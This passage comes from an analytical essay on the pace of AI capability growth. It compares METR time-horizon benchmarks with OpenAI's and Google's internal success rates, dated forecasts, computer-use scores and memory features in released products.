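The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's rate, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. On METR's tidier tasks, by contrast, the 80% horizon rose within months from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

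Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's data implied. He estimates the horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting it upward to account for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Google's figures imply a horizon of about 9 minutes. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

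The slow growth at 80% may partly result from how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) warned that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, because a two-parameter curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. When a model improves most on long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall. Success on OpenAI's longest tasks rose the most in relative terms. If the October curve were as steep as the March curve, its 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16. The 80% estimates are also the least reliable in the table, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

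Much of the difference between the benchmarks and internal work comes from how each measures human time. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster, so a task METR rates at ten hours might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. At 50% success, METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times the rough internal figure of 2 hours 13 minutes, so the experts' greater speed alone could explain most of that gap. At 80% success, a tenfold correction would still leave a more than threefold gap.

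But experienced people are faster because they have learned how the project works. Counting their time is a fair way to judge whether AI could replace them. Part of the gap may therefore come from the kind of local learning that the programmer's assistant lacks.

According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks its staff delegated may also have changed as the models improved. If staff began delegating harder tasks, the success rates understate how much the models improved.

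Success also depends heavily on the type of work. These are the published rates from TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
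| Writing software that runs and serves models | 25% |

AI does better at communication than at software, even though software is easier to check, so ease of checking alone doesn't determine what AI does well. One reason may be that faulty software stops working, while people may accept a mediocre summary without complaint. Software that serves models must also fit into a large existing system, whereas a benchmark problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it.

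The 29% success rate for building environments affects the cost of training. At that rate, a company would need three or four attempts to get each usable environment, which could still be cheap if someone could quickly identify the usable one.

Even with these failure rates, OpenAI's researchers find the agents very valuable. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its computing, for three months to keep access to the agents. The agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. At the company's public prices, the median researcher's use in October cost about $2,400 a day.

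People still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. Staff also think they are better than agents at choosing what to investigate, but one doubted that this advantage would last long.

These models are trained on tasks close to AI research, so their results in that field may overstate how well they do at other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability. Models that fall short of that standard can still be very useful, as the survey at OpenAI shows, but they could not yet simply take over the job.

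### Operating a computer

In June 2026, Patel expected AI's slow progress at using computers to speed up once AI could build replica websites to practise on. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reportedly scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well AI uses ordinary computer programs. If that score is typical, the slow progress was temporary, as Patel thought it might be.

It is less clear that replicas solved it. Companies were buying them, but OpenAI's agents had a low success rate at building environments, so AI probably wasn't producing good replicas without much human help. People may have built most of them, or picked the few good ones from many AI drafts. Better vision and reasoning from other training may also have carried over to computer use.

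As with the ARC games, estimating the cost of training the next skill from this gain requires knowing how much targeted practice contributed to it. Anthropic could measure that contribution by training one version of a model with the replicas and another without them, then comparing their scores.

An assistant that scores 89.3% could also make frequent mistakes at work. If each task succeeded independently at that rate, an assistant given ten tasks a day would complete all ten correctly on only about one day in three. Testers can restart a test after a mistake, but an assistant that orders 500 chairs instead of 50 has created a problem for its user, even if it would get the order right on the next attempt.

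### Predictions with dates

Forecasts with a date attached offer another check, because forecasters can't adjust them after seeing the result. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra soon decided her forecast was too low and explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original median, though it came from a new set of tasks.

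*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. Ord's argument about diminishing returns suggests a similar slowdown. It had not appeared by November, when Kinniment and colleagues found growth of tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The prediction still has another year to come true.

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, overestimated the speed of AI progress. According to Naam, its forecast for fast progress in coding had AI by late 2026 completing software tasks that take people months, whereas METR's figure is 27 hours, or less than four working days.

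| Forecast | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Longest horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Close, at 27 hours |
| Slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Not yet visible |
| Tasks of several months by late 2026 | Far too high |

The best of these forecasts stayed close to the recent trend. Forecasters who expected growth to speed up sharply or slow down have not been right so far. This modestly favours the efficiency view, which doesn't require a sudden change, but a trend can continue for a long time before reaching a limit.

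Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, and of the predictions made, this one bears most directly on the break view. Whether it comes true depends on what counts as satisfying. Notes and compressed records helped GPT-6 Astra learn new games faster than people, and an engineer might reasonably call that a solution for short tasks. The evidence is much less favourable for work that lasts months. Patel wrote in June that models still learned almost nothing from serving users. If a general assistant had since begun to turn daily experience into lasting skill, it should do well on the kind of work OpenAI and Epoch AI tested, but their autumn results show little sign of this. If a satisfying solution must also work over months, Douglas's prediction looks unlikely to come true by the end of the year.

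### Memory in released products

Products with a memory that lasts for months existed before 2026, but they generally stored facts outside the network, as Claude does with its notes on earlier chats. According to Transformer, this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, goes back to work by Meta's researchers in 2020 and is now almost universal. Google's Vertex AI service offers something closer to learning by letting a business train a LoRA for a Gemini model. However, the business has to choose the examples and start the training, so the model doesn't learn from its work automatically.

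xAI advertised a faster cycle for the whole model. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal log of AI news, records that its Grok 4.2 beta appeared in February 2026 with "rapid learning", which meant weekly improvements in place of retraining every few months. xAI had published no benchmark results for it at the time. Weekly updates would keep a model more current, but everyone would receive the same new version.

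| Product | What lasts | Whether the model's weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's memory of chats | Notes in a database | No |
| LoRA for Gemini on Vertex AI | A small set of added weights for one customer | Only the added ones, when the customer runs training |
| Grok 4.2's weekly updates | A new version for all users | Probably, though xAI's method is unclear |

A shared update also shouldn't include one company's private rules, because other customers have no use for them and the company might not want to share them. None of these products gives an assistant an intuitive understanding of the company's software that improves with each repair, unless someone collects the repairs and trains on them.

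### How far observation favours each view

Observed performance favours the efficiency view for work that fits in a system's context and that someone can check. The tasks systems can complete there have grown steadily longer for years, including in internal work, where success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The break view is better supported for work that depends on local knowledge or on judgement with slow feedback. AI has improved there too, but it still fails at many jobs that take an experienced employee less than half an hour.

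A company such as OpenAI could test whether lasting experience would close this gap by placing an agent in one team for six months and letting it keep all its notes. It could then give the same new tasks to that agent and to a fresh copy of the model with access to the team's ordinary files. If the experienced agent did no better, its notes would not substitute for six months of human learning. If it did much better and kept improving each month, frozen weights would seem a much smaller obstacle.
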